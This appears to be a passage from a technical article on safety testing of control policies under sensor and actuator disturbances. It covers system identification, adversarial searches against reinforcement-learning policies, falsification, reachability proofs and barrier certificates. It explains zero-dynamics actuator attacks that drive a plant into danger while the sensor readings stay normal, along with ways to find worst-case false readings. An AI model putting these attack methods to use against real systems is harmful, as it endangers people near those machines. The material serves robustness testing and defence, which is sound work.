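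For a ground robot, testers can use simple mechanics to set a bound on the disturbance from a plausible event. If a person pushes a 30 kg robot with 100 N for 0.3 seconds, its speed changes by 1 m/s. The test should limit both the force and its duration, since 100 N for three seconds would change the speed by ten times as much.

The tester can also record disturbances and, as in the gust rule, choose a size that occurs only once in a given number of hours. By the same arithmetic as for rare failures in random tests, confirming a rate of at most once in 70,000 hours takes about 210,000 hours without a disturbance of that size, or 2,100 hours for each robot in a fleet of 100. With less data, the tester has to extrapolate from smaller, more common disturbances and leave a margin for error.

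### Measuring mass, friction and delay

The ranges for altered parameters also need a source. Tessler and colleagues object that earlier work on robust decision processes did not make clear how to obtain the set of allowed transition probabilities. For physical parameters such as mass, engineers can use system identification. They send known commands to the plant, record its motion and choose the parameter values that minimise the squared differences between the recorded and predicted motion.

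Suppose a tester accelerates a car 25 times with a known net force of 2,000 N and measures an average acceleration of 1.60 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s² for single measurements. The average has a standard error of 0.01 m/s², and a margin of four standard errors gives a mass between about 1,220 and 1,280 kg. If the car may also carry 400 kg of passengers and luggage, the range for the test extends to 1,680 kg, so normal use adds far more to the range than measurement error does.

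The recorded motion must contain enough information to estimate the parameter. When a car drives at constant speed on a flat road, its acceleration is zero, so its mass does not affect the motion. Even during acceleration, the tester cannot separate the mass from an unknown engine force, because 2,000 N on 1,250 kg gives the same 1.60 m/s² as 2,400 N on 1,500 kg.

The tester should keep only the combinations of force and mass that fit the recordings. Allowing every combination within the two ranges would include the weaker force with the heavier car, which gives an acceleration of only 1.33 m/s² and contradicts the recordings. Adding a known load of 250 kg helps to distinguish the remaining combinations, because the acceleration falls to 1.33 m/s² for the lighter car with the weaker force and to 1.37 m/s² for the heavier car with the stronger force.

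Friction and delay vary during use, so one measurement is not enough. Friction often changes with temperature, wear and whether a joint is already moving, and the tested range should cover all of these. To measure a delay, the tester can send a sudden command and time the response. With 50 readings a second, each measurement is uncertain by up to 0.02 seconds. The bound should cover the longest delay under heavy computing load, rather than the average, because the longest delays are the most likely to make the plant unstable.

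Finally, the tester should check the fitted model on recordings not used to fit it. The remaining errors show the effect of what the model leaves out, such as uneven ground or flexible parts, and the tester can use them to set a bound on w in the loop equations.

### Actuator attacks that barely show in the readings

An attacker who controls an actuator can sometimes drive the plant into danger while its sensor readings stay almost unchanged. Control engineers call this a zero-dynamics attack. For example, suppose a cart balances a pole and its only sensor measures the cart's position. In principle, the position readings are enough to balance the pole, because a leaning pole pushes on the cart. But the attacker can add just enough motor force to cancel that push, so the readings look normal while the pole falls.

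If the pole is 1 m long with all its mass at the top, a small lean grows about 23-fold every second, so a lean of 0.01° reaches 10° in 2.2 seconds. For a mass of 1 kg, the extra motor force at 10° is only 1.7 N, so motor saturation may not prevent the attack.

For a linear plant, let x and y be the deviations in the state and the readings that the attack causes, with x′ = Ax + Bη and y = Cx. The attack is possible if there is a number z whose size is greater than 1, a nonzero deviation x₀ and an actuator error g such that

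(zI − A)x₀ = Bg and Cx₀ = 0

where I is the identity matrix. If the deviation starts at x₀ and the attacker adds zᵏg to the command at step k, the deviation becomes zᵏx₀. It grows at every step, but Cx₀ = 0 keeps it out of the readings. The policy therefore sends the same commands as it would without the attack. Engineers call z an unstable zero of the plant.

The attacker can start the plant slightly away from x₀. A very small initial error changes the readings only slightly, and a stable control loop then removes that change while the hidden deviation keeps growing. However, the attacker needs an accurate model, because errors in A or B make the attack more visible.

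If more independent actuators are under attack than there are sensors, the equations have more unknowns than conditions. They then have a solution for every z, so the attacker doesn't need an unstable zero.

A residual detector cannot bound these attacks if the readings still match its predictions, so the bound has to come from the actuator's own limits. For example, if z is negative, the attack has to reverse the command at every step, and the actuator's maximum speed may prevent the attack from growing large enough to do harm.

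Extra sensors can expose the attack. If the cart also has a sensor for the pole's angle, its readings show when the pole starts to fall. The policy may still fail to keep the pole upright, because the attacker controls the motor.

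## Searching for the worst perturbation within the bounds

Physical limits determine which perturbations a test allows, and the tester must then find the most harmful one. If the policy is fixed and has no memory, this search is an ordinary decision problem, which the tester can solve exactly by sweeping repeatedly over the states when the plant has few of them. For larger plants, testers use faster searches that can miss the worst case.

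### Random errors and gradient steps

Random search draws each perturbation from the allowed set without regard to the policy. It works for sensors, actuators and outside forces, and it needs only a simulator. But it rarely produces a constant bias or pushes every channel in a harmful direction at once.

If the policy is a neural network, the tester can calculate how a small change in each reading would change the command. One backward pass through the network gives this gradient for all readings together. The search also needs a measure of harm. A common choice is Q(s, a), the expected return if the plant receives the command a in state s and the policy then continues undisturbed. Some training methods produce a critic that estimates Q. Starting from the true reading s, the search repeats the step

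ŝ ← clip(ŝ − step size × ∇Q(s, π(ŝ)))

where the gradient is with respect to the false reading ŝ, and clip returns ŝ to the allowed set. The first argument of Q stays at s because the plant is still in its true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* corrected an earlier version that used the false reading in both places, and found the corrected search more successful.

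The search depends on the critic's accuracy. Many training methods learn only V, the value of a state, which is a poor guide for choosing false readings. For example, if a drone is flying at 50 m, a false reading that places it close to the ground has a low value, but it only makes the policy climb, which is harmless at that height.

For actuator errors, the search minimises Q(s, π(s) + η) over the error η. It needs no gradient through the policy, so it also works on a classical controller.

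### Searches that do not use the original critic

The maximal action difference (MAD) search looks for the reading that changes the command most. For a policy that draws its commands from a normal distribution with mean π(s) and covariance matrix Σ, it maximises

(π(s) − π(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (π(s) − π(ŝ))

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to commands that the policy normally varies little. The difference and its gradient are both zero at the true reading, so the search starts by adding random noise. MAD needs only the policy, but the largest change in a command isn't always the most harmful. For example, a slight swerve beside a cliff can do more damage than a sharp one on an empty road.

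Robust Sarsa trains a new critic for the finished policy. The tester records the policy's runs and adjusts Q(s, a) until it matches the reward plus γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's next command. Training also penalises large differences in Q between nearly identical commands. Without this penalty, the critic may show a steep drop in value that doesn't exist, which would mislead the search.

In 2020, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* compared these searches on three simulated walking robots. The table gives the average reward over 50 runs for policies with no special protection. All searches in a column had the same bound.

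| Search | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offsets | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Critic | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| MAD | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
| Robust Sarsa and MAD combined | 734 | 927 | 884 |

Random offsets reduced the Hopper policy's reward by 8 percent, while Robust Sarsa reduced it by 75 percent. On Walker2d, a tester who tried only random offsets, the critic attack and MAD would have found reward losses of at most 3 percent and called the policy robust, but Robust Sarsa reduced the reward by 80 percent at the same bound. The critic attack is probably weaker here than it could be, because the training method learned only V.

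A search can also miss the worst perturbations if it targets what the policy was trained to resist. Another Hopper policy in the paper was trained to keep its commands steady under offsets within the bound, and MAD searches for offsets that change those commands. The policy scored 3,704 without offsets and 3,443 under MAD, but only 1,236 under Robust Sarsa.

### Adversaries that plan several steps ahead

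All these searches choose each offset separately, so they can miss harm that takes several steps. Suppose a robot walks along a ledge and earns a reward of 1 per step. One false reading would make it pause and lose 1. Another would make it step towards the edge and lose only 0.5, because the undisturbed policy steps straight back. A search guided by Q picks the pause every time. Two steps in a row towards the edge would make the robot fall and lose all its future reward, but Q doesn't reflect this because it measures the expected return if the attack stops after one step.

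In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to minimise the policy's total reward. The adversary is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs an offset, which the software clips to the bound. The method treats the policy as part of the simulator, so it needs no gradients from the policy and works on any controller that the tester can run.

The trained adversary cut Hopper's reward from 3,167 to 636, compared with 794 for Robust Sarsa in the same study. The difference was larger on two other robots. Robust Sarsa cut Ant's reward from 5,687 to 268 and HalfCheetah's from 7,117 to 489, so both robots had practically stopped. The trained adversary made them move backwards, which lowered their rewards to −872 and −660.

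These results took a lot of computing because Zhang and colleagues ran hundreds of adversaries against each policy to find its lowest reward. The two papers report different average rewards for Hopper under random offsets, 2,915 in 2020 and 2,101 in 2021, although the bound and the undisturbed reward were the same. With 50 runs each, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, so the random tests probably differed in some detail.

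### Choosing the command first

An adversary that outputs false readings has more to learn when there are more readings. A policy for an Atari video game receives images with thousands of pixels but chooses from at most 18 joystick commands. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, therefore split the search into two stages:

1. A neural network called the director learns by trial and error how the policy's command probabilities should change, for example towards "left" and away from "fire".
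2. A procedure called the actor uses the policy's gradients to find the allowed reading that pushes the probabilities furthest in that direction.

Sun and colleagues prove that at least one worst adversary always pushes as far as the bound allows. The director therefore only has to learn a direction, and for Atari it chooses 18 numbers instead of a whole image. They report that their method beat earlier attacks across a range of Atari games and simulated robots. The guarantee assumes that both stages find exact solutions, but gradient steps in the second stage may not find the reading that pushes furthest.

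Sun and colleagues point out that the first stage can also attack actuators. But a director trained to attack sensors has learned only from command changes that sensor readings within the allowed bound can cause, so testing actuators requires retraining it with the actuators' own bound.

| Search | What it needs | Use on sensors | Use on actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A simulator | Yes | Yes |
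| Critic gradient | A critic, plus the policy's gradients for sensors | Yes | Yes |
| MAD | The policy's gradients | Yes | No, because all corners of a box change the command equally |
| Robust Sarsa | Recorded runs, plus the policy's gradients for sensors | Yes | Yes |
| Trained adversary | Many simulated runs | Yes | Yes |
| Two-stage | Many simulated runs and the policy's gradients | Yes | First stage only |

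Searching for the worst actuator error often takes less computation than searching for the worst sensor error because most robots have fewer actuators than sensor readings. Hopper has 11 readings and three joints, so the box of allowed reading errors has 2,048 corners and the box of allowed joint errors has eight. A tester could calculate Q at all eight at each step, although the worst error may not be at a corner. Ant has 111 readings, which gives more than 10³³ corners. A gradient step is still practical for Ant, but a trained adversary has to learn by trial and error which of the 111 readings matter.

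### Where these searches stood in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods look for the channels where perturbations have the most effect. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a simulated four-wheeled robot that had to avoid hazards on its way to a goal. Offsets spread evenly over all channels made the robot stray slightly, but it still arrived. With the same total offset concentrated on readings from in front of it, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal. The full method learns which channels to disturb and also tries to drive the robot into a wide variety of states.

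Concentrating the offsets on a few channels helps the adversary only if the bound limits their combined size, as an ellipsoid does. If each channel has its own limit, the adversary gains nothing by leaving a channel undisturbed, unless an offset there would help the policy.

Other studies now use the 2020 searches mainly for comparison and measure safety violations instead of lost reward. Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching hazards. At their largest bound, the violation rate was 11.4 percent under MAD and 74.6 percent under a search aimed at the safety requirement. These figures can't be compared directly with the Hopper results, because the task and the measure are different, but they show that the choice of search still has a large effect.

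### Why low reward is the wrong target

A search for offsets that lower the reward can find ones that make the plant safer. For example, false readings that stop a car leave it with no reward but also keep it from hitting anything. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* argues that a safety tester should sometimes look for offsets that raise the reward instead.

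The best safe policy earns the most reward possible while keeping its safety cost below a threshold, so any policy that earns more must exceed the threshold. A policy combined with an adversary that falsifies its readings is also a policy. So if the adversary's offsets raise the reward of the best safe policy, they must also make it unsafe. In practice, a trained policy is rarely the best possible one, so a small rise in reward doesn't prove a violation.

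The researchers tested this on a car, a drone and the four-legged Ant. In the Run tasks, the robots earn reward for speed but incur a cost for leaving a corridor or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, the reward is for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region. The researchers trained policies from five random seeds per task and ran each for 50 episodes under each search. One search moved up the gradient of a reward critic, and another moved up the gradient of a cost critic. A third, included for comparison, was a version of MAD that acts only where the cost critic indicates danger. Each entry gives the average reward, then the average cost.

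| Task | No offsets | MAD near danger | Cost-raising | Reward-raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 559 / 3.7 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0 | 345 / 1.8 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 702 / 2.5 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 407 / 22 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 635 / 29 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 185 / 5.3 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

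On Car-Run, the reward-raising search increased the cost from 0.16 to 184 and the reward by 11 percent. An operator who monitored only the reward would have thought the car was doing better than usual. Ordinary MAD, which attacks everywhere, lowered the reward but did not reliably raise the cost. On Car-Circle, it caused less cost than random offsets did.

The table also shows that both critic-based searches missed the worst case. On Drone-Circle, the reward-raising search cut the reward from 707 to 122, although it could have kept the reward at 707 by leaving the readings unchanged. On Ant-Run, the reward-raising search caused nearly twice as much cost as the cost-raising search, so the cost-raising search did not find the highest cost. One likely reason is that the critics predict what happens if the policy continues undisturbed, although the attack goes on. The true worst costs may therefore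 be higher than any in the table.

A cost critic can be especially uninformative for a policy that rarely breaks its limits. Fan and colleagues found that the cost critic for their small wheeled robot was almost flat within the bound. Following its gradient mainly reduced the throttle and drove the robot off its track in only three of ten runs.

### Searching with recordings of safe behaviour

A tester may not have the policy's code, for example when a supplier delivers a sealed controller. Fan and colleagues developed a search whose only information about the policy is 20 recorded runs of safe behaviour. It also needs a simulator of the task and the task's reward. The search builds three models:

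1. A dynamics model learns from the recordings to predict the next readings from the current readings and command.
2. A substitute policy learns the task in the simulator.
3. A danger score learns to give low values to readings from the safe recordings and high values to readings from the substitute policy's runs. The substitute policy in turn learns to avoid high scores.

At each step of a test, the search feeds a false reading to the substitute policy, predicts the result with the dynamics model and calculates the danger score. It adjusts the reading over 25 gradient steps to raise that score, then feeds the final reading to the real policy.

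The danger score is trained to tell two sets of runs apart, without labels for actual violations. To test whether it contributes anything, the researchers trained other scores on shuffled labels and used the real policy's gradients for the comparison. On DroneRun, the average cost was 267 with the proper score and 84 with the scores trained on shuffled labels, so the proper score had captured something relevant to safety.

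Fan and colleagues tested their search on five simulated tasks, with three bounds for each. In 12 of the 15 cases, it caused more safety cost than random offsets. In seven, it also caused more than the searches that used the policy's own reward and cost critics. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the cost is the number of steps above 10 km/h. At the largest bound, the average cost rose from 0.01 to 11.93, while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. On DroneRun, a larger bound raised the cost from 9 to 256 and the reward from 829 to 964.

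The search could also use recordings of a different safe policy for the same task, and the median attack then caused 1.03 times as much cost as with recordings of the policy under test. On CarRun, where violations were rare, the search sometimes failed with a policy's own recordings but worked with another policy's.

In the other three cases, the search did worse than random offsets. On DroneRun with offsets of up to 0.10, it caused an average cost of 66, compared with 129 for random offsets in a separate set of 20 runs. A substitute policy can react to a false reading differently from the real policy, so a carefully chosen offset may have little effect. Testers should therefore always run random search as well, since it takes little compute.

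This weakness also makes it harder to judge defences. Three DroneRun policies trained with disturbed readings incurred costs of 108 to 259 under the same search, compared with 66 for the unprotected policy. The search had performed poorly on the unprotected policy, so this doesn't show that the training made the others less safe. Policies trained to keep their commands steady did better. One reduced the cost on DroneRun to zero, but without offsets it earned less than half the unprotected policy's reward.

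### Testing against a written requirement

Falsification is the search for a run that violates a requirement. Testers often write the requirement in signal temporal logic, which combines inequalities with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The formula assigns each run a number, called its robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it.

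For the requirement that a car always stays at or below 33 m/s, the robustness is the smallest value of 33 − speed during the run. A run that peaks at 31.5 m/s scores 1.5, and one that peaks at 32.6 m/s scores 0.4. Both runs are safe, but the second is closer to a violation, so the search continues from that run. In a requirement, "always" takes the lowest robustness value over time, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of two values.

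When a requirement combines several conditions, the search can overlook a possible violation of one of them. If the car must also keep a gap of at least 5 m, the robustness is the lower of 33 − speed and gap − 5. With a speed margin of 1 m/s and a gap margin of 3 m, the search tries only to increase the speed, although one hard braking manoeuvre could use up the 3 m. To avoid this, the tester can divide each margin by a typical value for that quantity or search for each violation separately.

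Jiang and colleagues use the same formula to explain why reward-lowering attacks can miss violations. Their policies had to reach a goal eventually and always avoid danger, and the reward was the robustness of the whole requirement, which is the lower of the goal and safety values. Until the robot reaches the goal, the goal value is negative and the safety value is positive, so the reward equals the goal value. An attack that lowers the reward then only keeps the robot away from its goal. Jiang and colleagues expect such attacks to work better on policies whose reward subtracts a penalty for every violation.

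Their own search first picks the command that brings the next state closest to a violation, then finds a sensor reading that makes the policy issue that command. A tester who cannot predict the next state can train an adversary on the reversed safety requirement to supply the command. If the policy is unknown, the tester can use a substitute policy. The table gives violation rates at a bound of 0.10. Without offsets, the rates were below 2 percent for all the policies.

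| Task | Policy and dynamics known | Neither known | Best of three earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal (reach a goal past hazards) | 45% | 21% | 7% |
| CarCircle (drive inside walls) | 84% | 17% | 9% |
| DC motor position | 34% | 19% | 17% |
| Bicycle | 45% | 26% | 18% |

Much of the improvement comes from knowing the policy and the plant. On the motor, the search without that knowledge was only slightly better than the earlier attacks. Jiang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the falsified readings violate the safety requirement, although their search uses the predicted true state. A tester who adopts their method should count violations in the true state, since false readings can show a collision that never happened.

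Many falsification methods need no gradients, so they also work on classical controllers and on software with many branches. Jiang and colleagues describe several, including simulated annealing, which changes a disturbance at random and sometimes accepts a worse result, which helps it escape local optima. Another method divides the state space into cells, looks for a path through them to a violation, and then refines the cells to make the path more accurate.

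The number of channels strongly affects these methods. A one-minute run with 17 channels and ten readings a second has 10,200 separate offsets. If the tester instead chooses five values per channel and interpolates between them, the search sets only 85 numbers. But the search then can't produce errors that change sign at every step, such as those that pushed the cart with a gain of 15 past its 0.5 m limit.

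### Looking for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing, one of the methods in Corso and colleagues' survey, looks for the most probable disturbances that lead to a failure. The tester gives every disturbance a probability and trains an adversary with these rewards:

- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose
- at the end of a run without a failure, a large penalty that grows with the distance from failure

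Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the adversary gets the highest reward for the most likely one. The distance term guides the search before it has found any failure. If the penalty for not causing a failure is too small, the adversary gets the highest reward by choosing ordinary disturbances that cause none.

Suppose a drone's altimeter has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The drone crashes after a single error of 0.5 m or after ten successive errors of 0.15 m. Relative to a run without errors, the logarithm of the probability density is −0.5² / (2 × 0.1²) = −12.5 for the single error and −10 × 0.15² / (2 × 0.1²) = −11.25 for the ten smaller ones. The ten smaller errors are therefore about 3.5 times as likely as the single error. A worst-case search with a bound of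 0.5 m would rank the two crashes equally.

The result depends on the probabilities the tester assumes. Under the same model, a constant bias of 0.1 m over 1,000 steps has a log-probability of −500, so the search would almost never choose it, even though a real altimeter can easily have such a bias. If the tester instead draws one bias per run with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the log-probability of a 0.1 m bias is only −0.5.

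The method works for sensors, actuators and outside forces if the tester can assign probabilities to all of them. But the most likely failing run doesn't give the overall probability of failure, since many other runs may also fail. The tester also still needs a worst-case search if an attacker might be involved, because an attacker doesn't choose errors according to the probabilities of ordinary noise.

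### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure does not prove that the policy is safe within the bound. If a policy passes enough independent random runs, the tester can claim a low failure rate under the distribution from which the errors were drawn. A guided search does not support even this claim, because its runs are not a random sample.

Even a strong search can miss a failure that an older one found. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* reports a Walker2d policy, trained to resist offsets, that scored 4,487 without them and 2,168 under offsets found by the Robust Sarsa search. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested what appears to be the same policy at the same bound. The average and spread of its scores without offsets match those in the earlier paper. Their trained adversary, the strongest search in their study,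 reduced the score only to 2,908.

Two checks can reveal that a search is too weak. The tester can run the search on a policy with a known weakness to see whether it finds the failure. A larger bound also includes every perturbation from a smaller one, so the policy's worst result should never improve as the bound grows. If it does, the tester can start the search at the larger bound from the worst perturbation found at the smaller one.

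The tester can also run the search for longer. In the 2020 study, ten gradient steps per image reduced an unprotected policy's score in the Atari game Pong from a perfect 21 to −21, the lowest possible. Against the most resistant Atari policies, increasing the steps from ten to 50 did no further damage. That makes it less likely that the search stopped too early, but a different kind of search might still find a failure.

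## Proving that no perturbation within the bounds causes a failure

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the bound causes a specified failure, including perturbations that no search has tried. One way to obtain a certificate is to compute every state the plant could reach. Another is to find a function of the state that shows the plant can never leave the safe set.

### Carrying the set of possible states forward

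Reachability analysis starts with the set X of all possible starting states. It computes the set X′ of all states the plant could reach one step later under any allowed perturbation, then repeats this from X′. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no perturbation within the bound can cause a failure during those steps.

The two kinds of perturbation enter the calculation at different points:

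sensor offsets: X′ contains f(x, π(x + δ)) for every x in X and every allowed δ

actuator errors: X′ contains f(x, π(x) + η) for every x in X and every allowed η

Here f includes the actuator's saturation, and a perfect sensor would show x. For sensor offsets, the tester has to find every command the policy could issue for any allowed reading at every step. For actuator errors, the tester only has to find the commands for the true states and then add the error.

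*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes computing the exact sets as intractable for nonlinear plants with neural-network policies. Software therefore computes an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, the policy is safe. If it does, the policy may have a fault, or the over-approximation may be too loose.

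The cart from the earlier worked example shows how quickly a loose calculation can fail. With a gain of 2, it follows

x′ = x − 0.2(x + δ)

Suppose the cart starts within 0.1 m of its target and the offset δ is at most 0.3 m in either direction. Collecting the terms in x gives x′ = 0.8x − 0.2δ, so after one step the cart is at most 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14 m away. A calculation that ignores how the reading depends on the position allows any reading between −0.4 and 0.4 m, which gives a limit of 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.18 m. But reaching 0.18 m would require a reading of −0.4 m when the cart is at 0.1 m, and that offset of −0.5 m is outside the bound.

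The table repeats both calculations over more steps. All the figures are the author's arithmetic.

| Steps | Exact largest distance | Distance with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 m | 0.18 m |
| 2 | 0.17 m | 0.28 m |
| 4 | 0.22 m | 0.53 m |
| 10 | 0.28 m | 2.18 m |
| 20 | 0.30 m | 15.0 m |

The true distance never exceeds 0.3 m, but the shortcut can't certify a 0.5 m limit beyond the third step. It multiplies the previous range by 1.2 instead of 0.8 at every step because it ignores how the policy steers the cart back. The shortcut also fails for actuator errors if the tester treats the command as unrelated to the position.

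Software can avoid much of this looseness by tracking formulas in terms of the state instead of plain ranges. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats the plant and the policy as one calculation and bounds its result. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding the policy's command and advancing the plant with that command held constant, and represents both with polynomials plus an error range. A third option is to bound many steps at once, which avoids adding a new error at each step but makes the expression harder to bound.

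Unlike the cart's formula, a neural network doesn't simplify exactly, so a common method bounds its output between two linear functions. The gap between these functions usually widens as the range of possible inputs grows. Sensor offsets widen that range at every step, so they can make a neural policy harder to certify even when their effect on the plant is small.

### Working backwards from the failure

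Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from the unsafe states and works out which other states can lead to them. Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as 0.5 m minus the cart's distance from its target. In discrete time, the smallest margin that the adversary can force from step k onwards is

V_k(x) = min of l(x) and the lowest V_{k+1}(f(x, π(x + δ))) over all allowed δ

The calculation starts with V = l at the final step. If V₀(x) is positive, the policy is safe from state x through the final step. For actuator errors, π(x) + η replaces π(x + δ). The formula treats each true state separately, so each sensor reading stays paired with the state that produced it.

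*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a continuous-time method, to policies that act on faulty state estimates. The standard method solves for the best possible controller and assumes that the controller receives the true state. When the policy is fixed, only the adversary has choices to make, so sensor errors can be treated as another disturbance. For a simple policy, such as a linear one, the calculation can be exact and also gives the errors that cause a failure.

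For a neural network, Lin and colleagues find the lowest and highest value of each command at each state, then let the adversary choose any combination. This is safe but can be too pessimistic. For the earlier robot with two driven wheels, separate ranges would let both wheels speed up at once, so the calculation would report a speed limit violation that no sensor error could cause. Lin and colleagues suggest replacing the box formed by these ranges with a tighter shape, which takes more computation.

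V is usually computed on a grid of states, which limits the size of the plant. With 100 points per variable, a plant with three state variables needs a million grid points and one with 12 needs 10²⁴. One case study is an aircraft with three state variables that taxis at 5 m/s. Its policy uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to it. The proof models image errors as a bounded error in these estimates, so it applies only if the image software's errors always stay within that bound in use.

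### The smallest sensor error that causes a failure

A tester may also want to know how large the sensor errors can become before a failure is possible. For a policy that picks from a finite list of commands, a tree search can answer this for a given starting state:

1. Each node of the tree is a true state, and each branch is a command that the policy might issue there.
2. For each command, a neural-network verifier finds the smallest sensor error that makes the policy choose it. It does this by repeatedly halving the range of possible error sizes.
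3. The error needed for a path is the largest error at any of its steps. The search always extends the path that needs the least.
4. The first path to reach an unsafe state gives the smallest error that can cause a failure.

All smaller errors are therefore safe when the system starts in that state, within the chosen number of steps and the tolerance of the verifier's search. If the tester stops early, the error level reached so far is still a valid safe bound. Actuator errors don't require the second step, because the bound determines which commands the adversary may substitute.

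This search was tested on four systems: two standard simulations (a cart balancing a pole and a spacecraft landing on the moon), a set of networks that steer an aircraft away from collisions, and a policy that flies one aircraft in formation with another. The paper reports failures with errors under 1 percent of each variable's range. Its detailed results support this for collision avoidance, where 0.63 percent was enough, but formation flying needed 7.1 percent, which corresponds to a position error of just under 100 feet.

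The exact minimum also shows how close ordinary attacks come to the worst case. From one starting state of the cart and pole, the smallest error that caused a failure was 1.6 percent. The developers ran three other attacks 50 times each from the same state.

| Attack | Smallest error with any failure | Smallest error with a failure every time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adversary | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Attack at steps chosen by a planning model | 13.2% | 18.5% |
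| Attack when the policy strongly prefers one command | 14.7% | 23.9% |

The trained adversary from Zhang and colleagues (2021) came very close to the minimum. A tester who used only one of the other two methods would have overestimated the tolerable error about eightfold. However, these figures come from a single task with runs of 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds at the simulation's usual rate, and a longer run might fail with a smaller error.

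The proof doesn't cover all starting states either. For collision avoidance, the developers used a statistical method to choose which collisions to trace backwards. This gave a minimum of 0.65 percent, but they found a lower value, 0.63 percent, by checking a regular grid. An even lower value could lie between the grid's points.

Replacing a continuous policy with one that chooses from a fixed list of commands can also change the result. The formation policy in the test chose from 16 combinations of rudder and throttle. When the developers gave the same false readings to the original policy, which can output any value in between, the aircraft came close but never collided.

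### Certified safety with camera images

An image has far more channels than a list of positions and speeds, and its pixels don't directly show whether the plant is safe. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) therefore splits the policy into two networks. The first estimates the positions of other vehicles from an image, and the second chooses a command from those positions.

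For a given limit on the change to each pixel, the method first bounds the positions that the first network could output. It then bounds the value that the second network assigns to each command across those positions, and keeps every command that could have the best value. A simulator computes the true states that these commands lead to, and the process repeats from there. If no path reaches an unsafe state, the method raises the pixel limit and repeats the analysis. It returns the last limit it certified.

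This is a lower bound on the true tolerance because the first step puts the possible positions in a box, which may include combinations that no altered image could produce. The method may therefore follow commands that the policy would never issue. The tree search for the smallest error avoids this by finding an actual false reading that produces each command.

Wu and colleagues tested three simulated driving tasks over 5, 10 and 15 steps. The number of possible command sequences grows quickly with the number of steps, but most sequences require larger pixel changes than the limit allows. At 10 steps, the method examined less than 0.01 percent of the full tree of sequences.

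The certified limits depended strongly on training. Neither ordinary training nor a basic form of training with altered images gave a useful certificate. The most consistent results came from training the whole policy against altered images and separately training the first network to report the right positions despite the changes. This training used changes of one to three brightness levels.

The proof assumes that the starting state is known and that the simulator always produces the same next state for a given state and command. In the highway task, the other vehicles also drive at constant speed, so the certificate covers altered images but not unexpected braking by other vehicles.

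### Two matching barrier certificates

A barrier certificate avoids computing reachable sets. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The plant stays safe if h never falls faster than the rate α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This means h can fall only slowly near the boundary and cannot fall at all on it.

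In continuous time, let a(x) be the rate at which h changes without a command, and b(x)u the change that the command u adds. The condition is then

a(x) + b(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

A function h for which such commands always exist is called a control barrier function. Engineers often use it in a safety filter, which replaces the policy's command with the closest one that meets the condition. The resulting guarantee applies to the policy and filter together, not to the policy alone.

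Each kind of perturbation requires a stricter condition. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, consider an estimate x̂ that may differ from the true state by up to ε. They require

a(x̂) + b(x̂)u − ε(L_a + L_α + L_b‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

L_a, L_α and L_b limit how fast a(x), α(h(x)) and b(x) change with the state. The subtracted term covers the largest error that a wrong estimate can cause in the condition. It grows with the size of the command because the filter's prediction of the command's effect may also be wrong.

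Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, let an error d enter the plant with the command and require

a(x) + b(x)u − ‖b(x)‖² ≥ −α(h(x))

The error can lower the rate of change of h by at most ‖b(x)‖‖d‖. The added term offsets all but at most ‖d‖²/4 of this, because ‖b(x)‖² − ‖b(x)‖‖d‖ is never less than −‖d‖²/4. The plant may therefore leave the original safe set, but the size of the error limits how far.

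| | Measurement-robust | Input-to-state safe |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Wrong state estimate | Error added to the command |
| What the filter needs | The error bound ε and the true limits on a, α(h) and b | The true state |
| What stays safe | The original safe set | A larger set that grows with the error |

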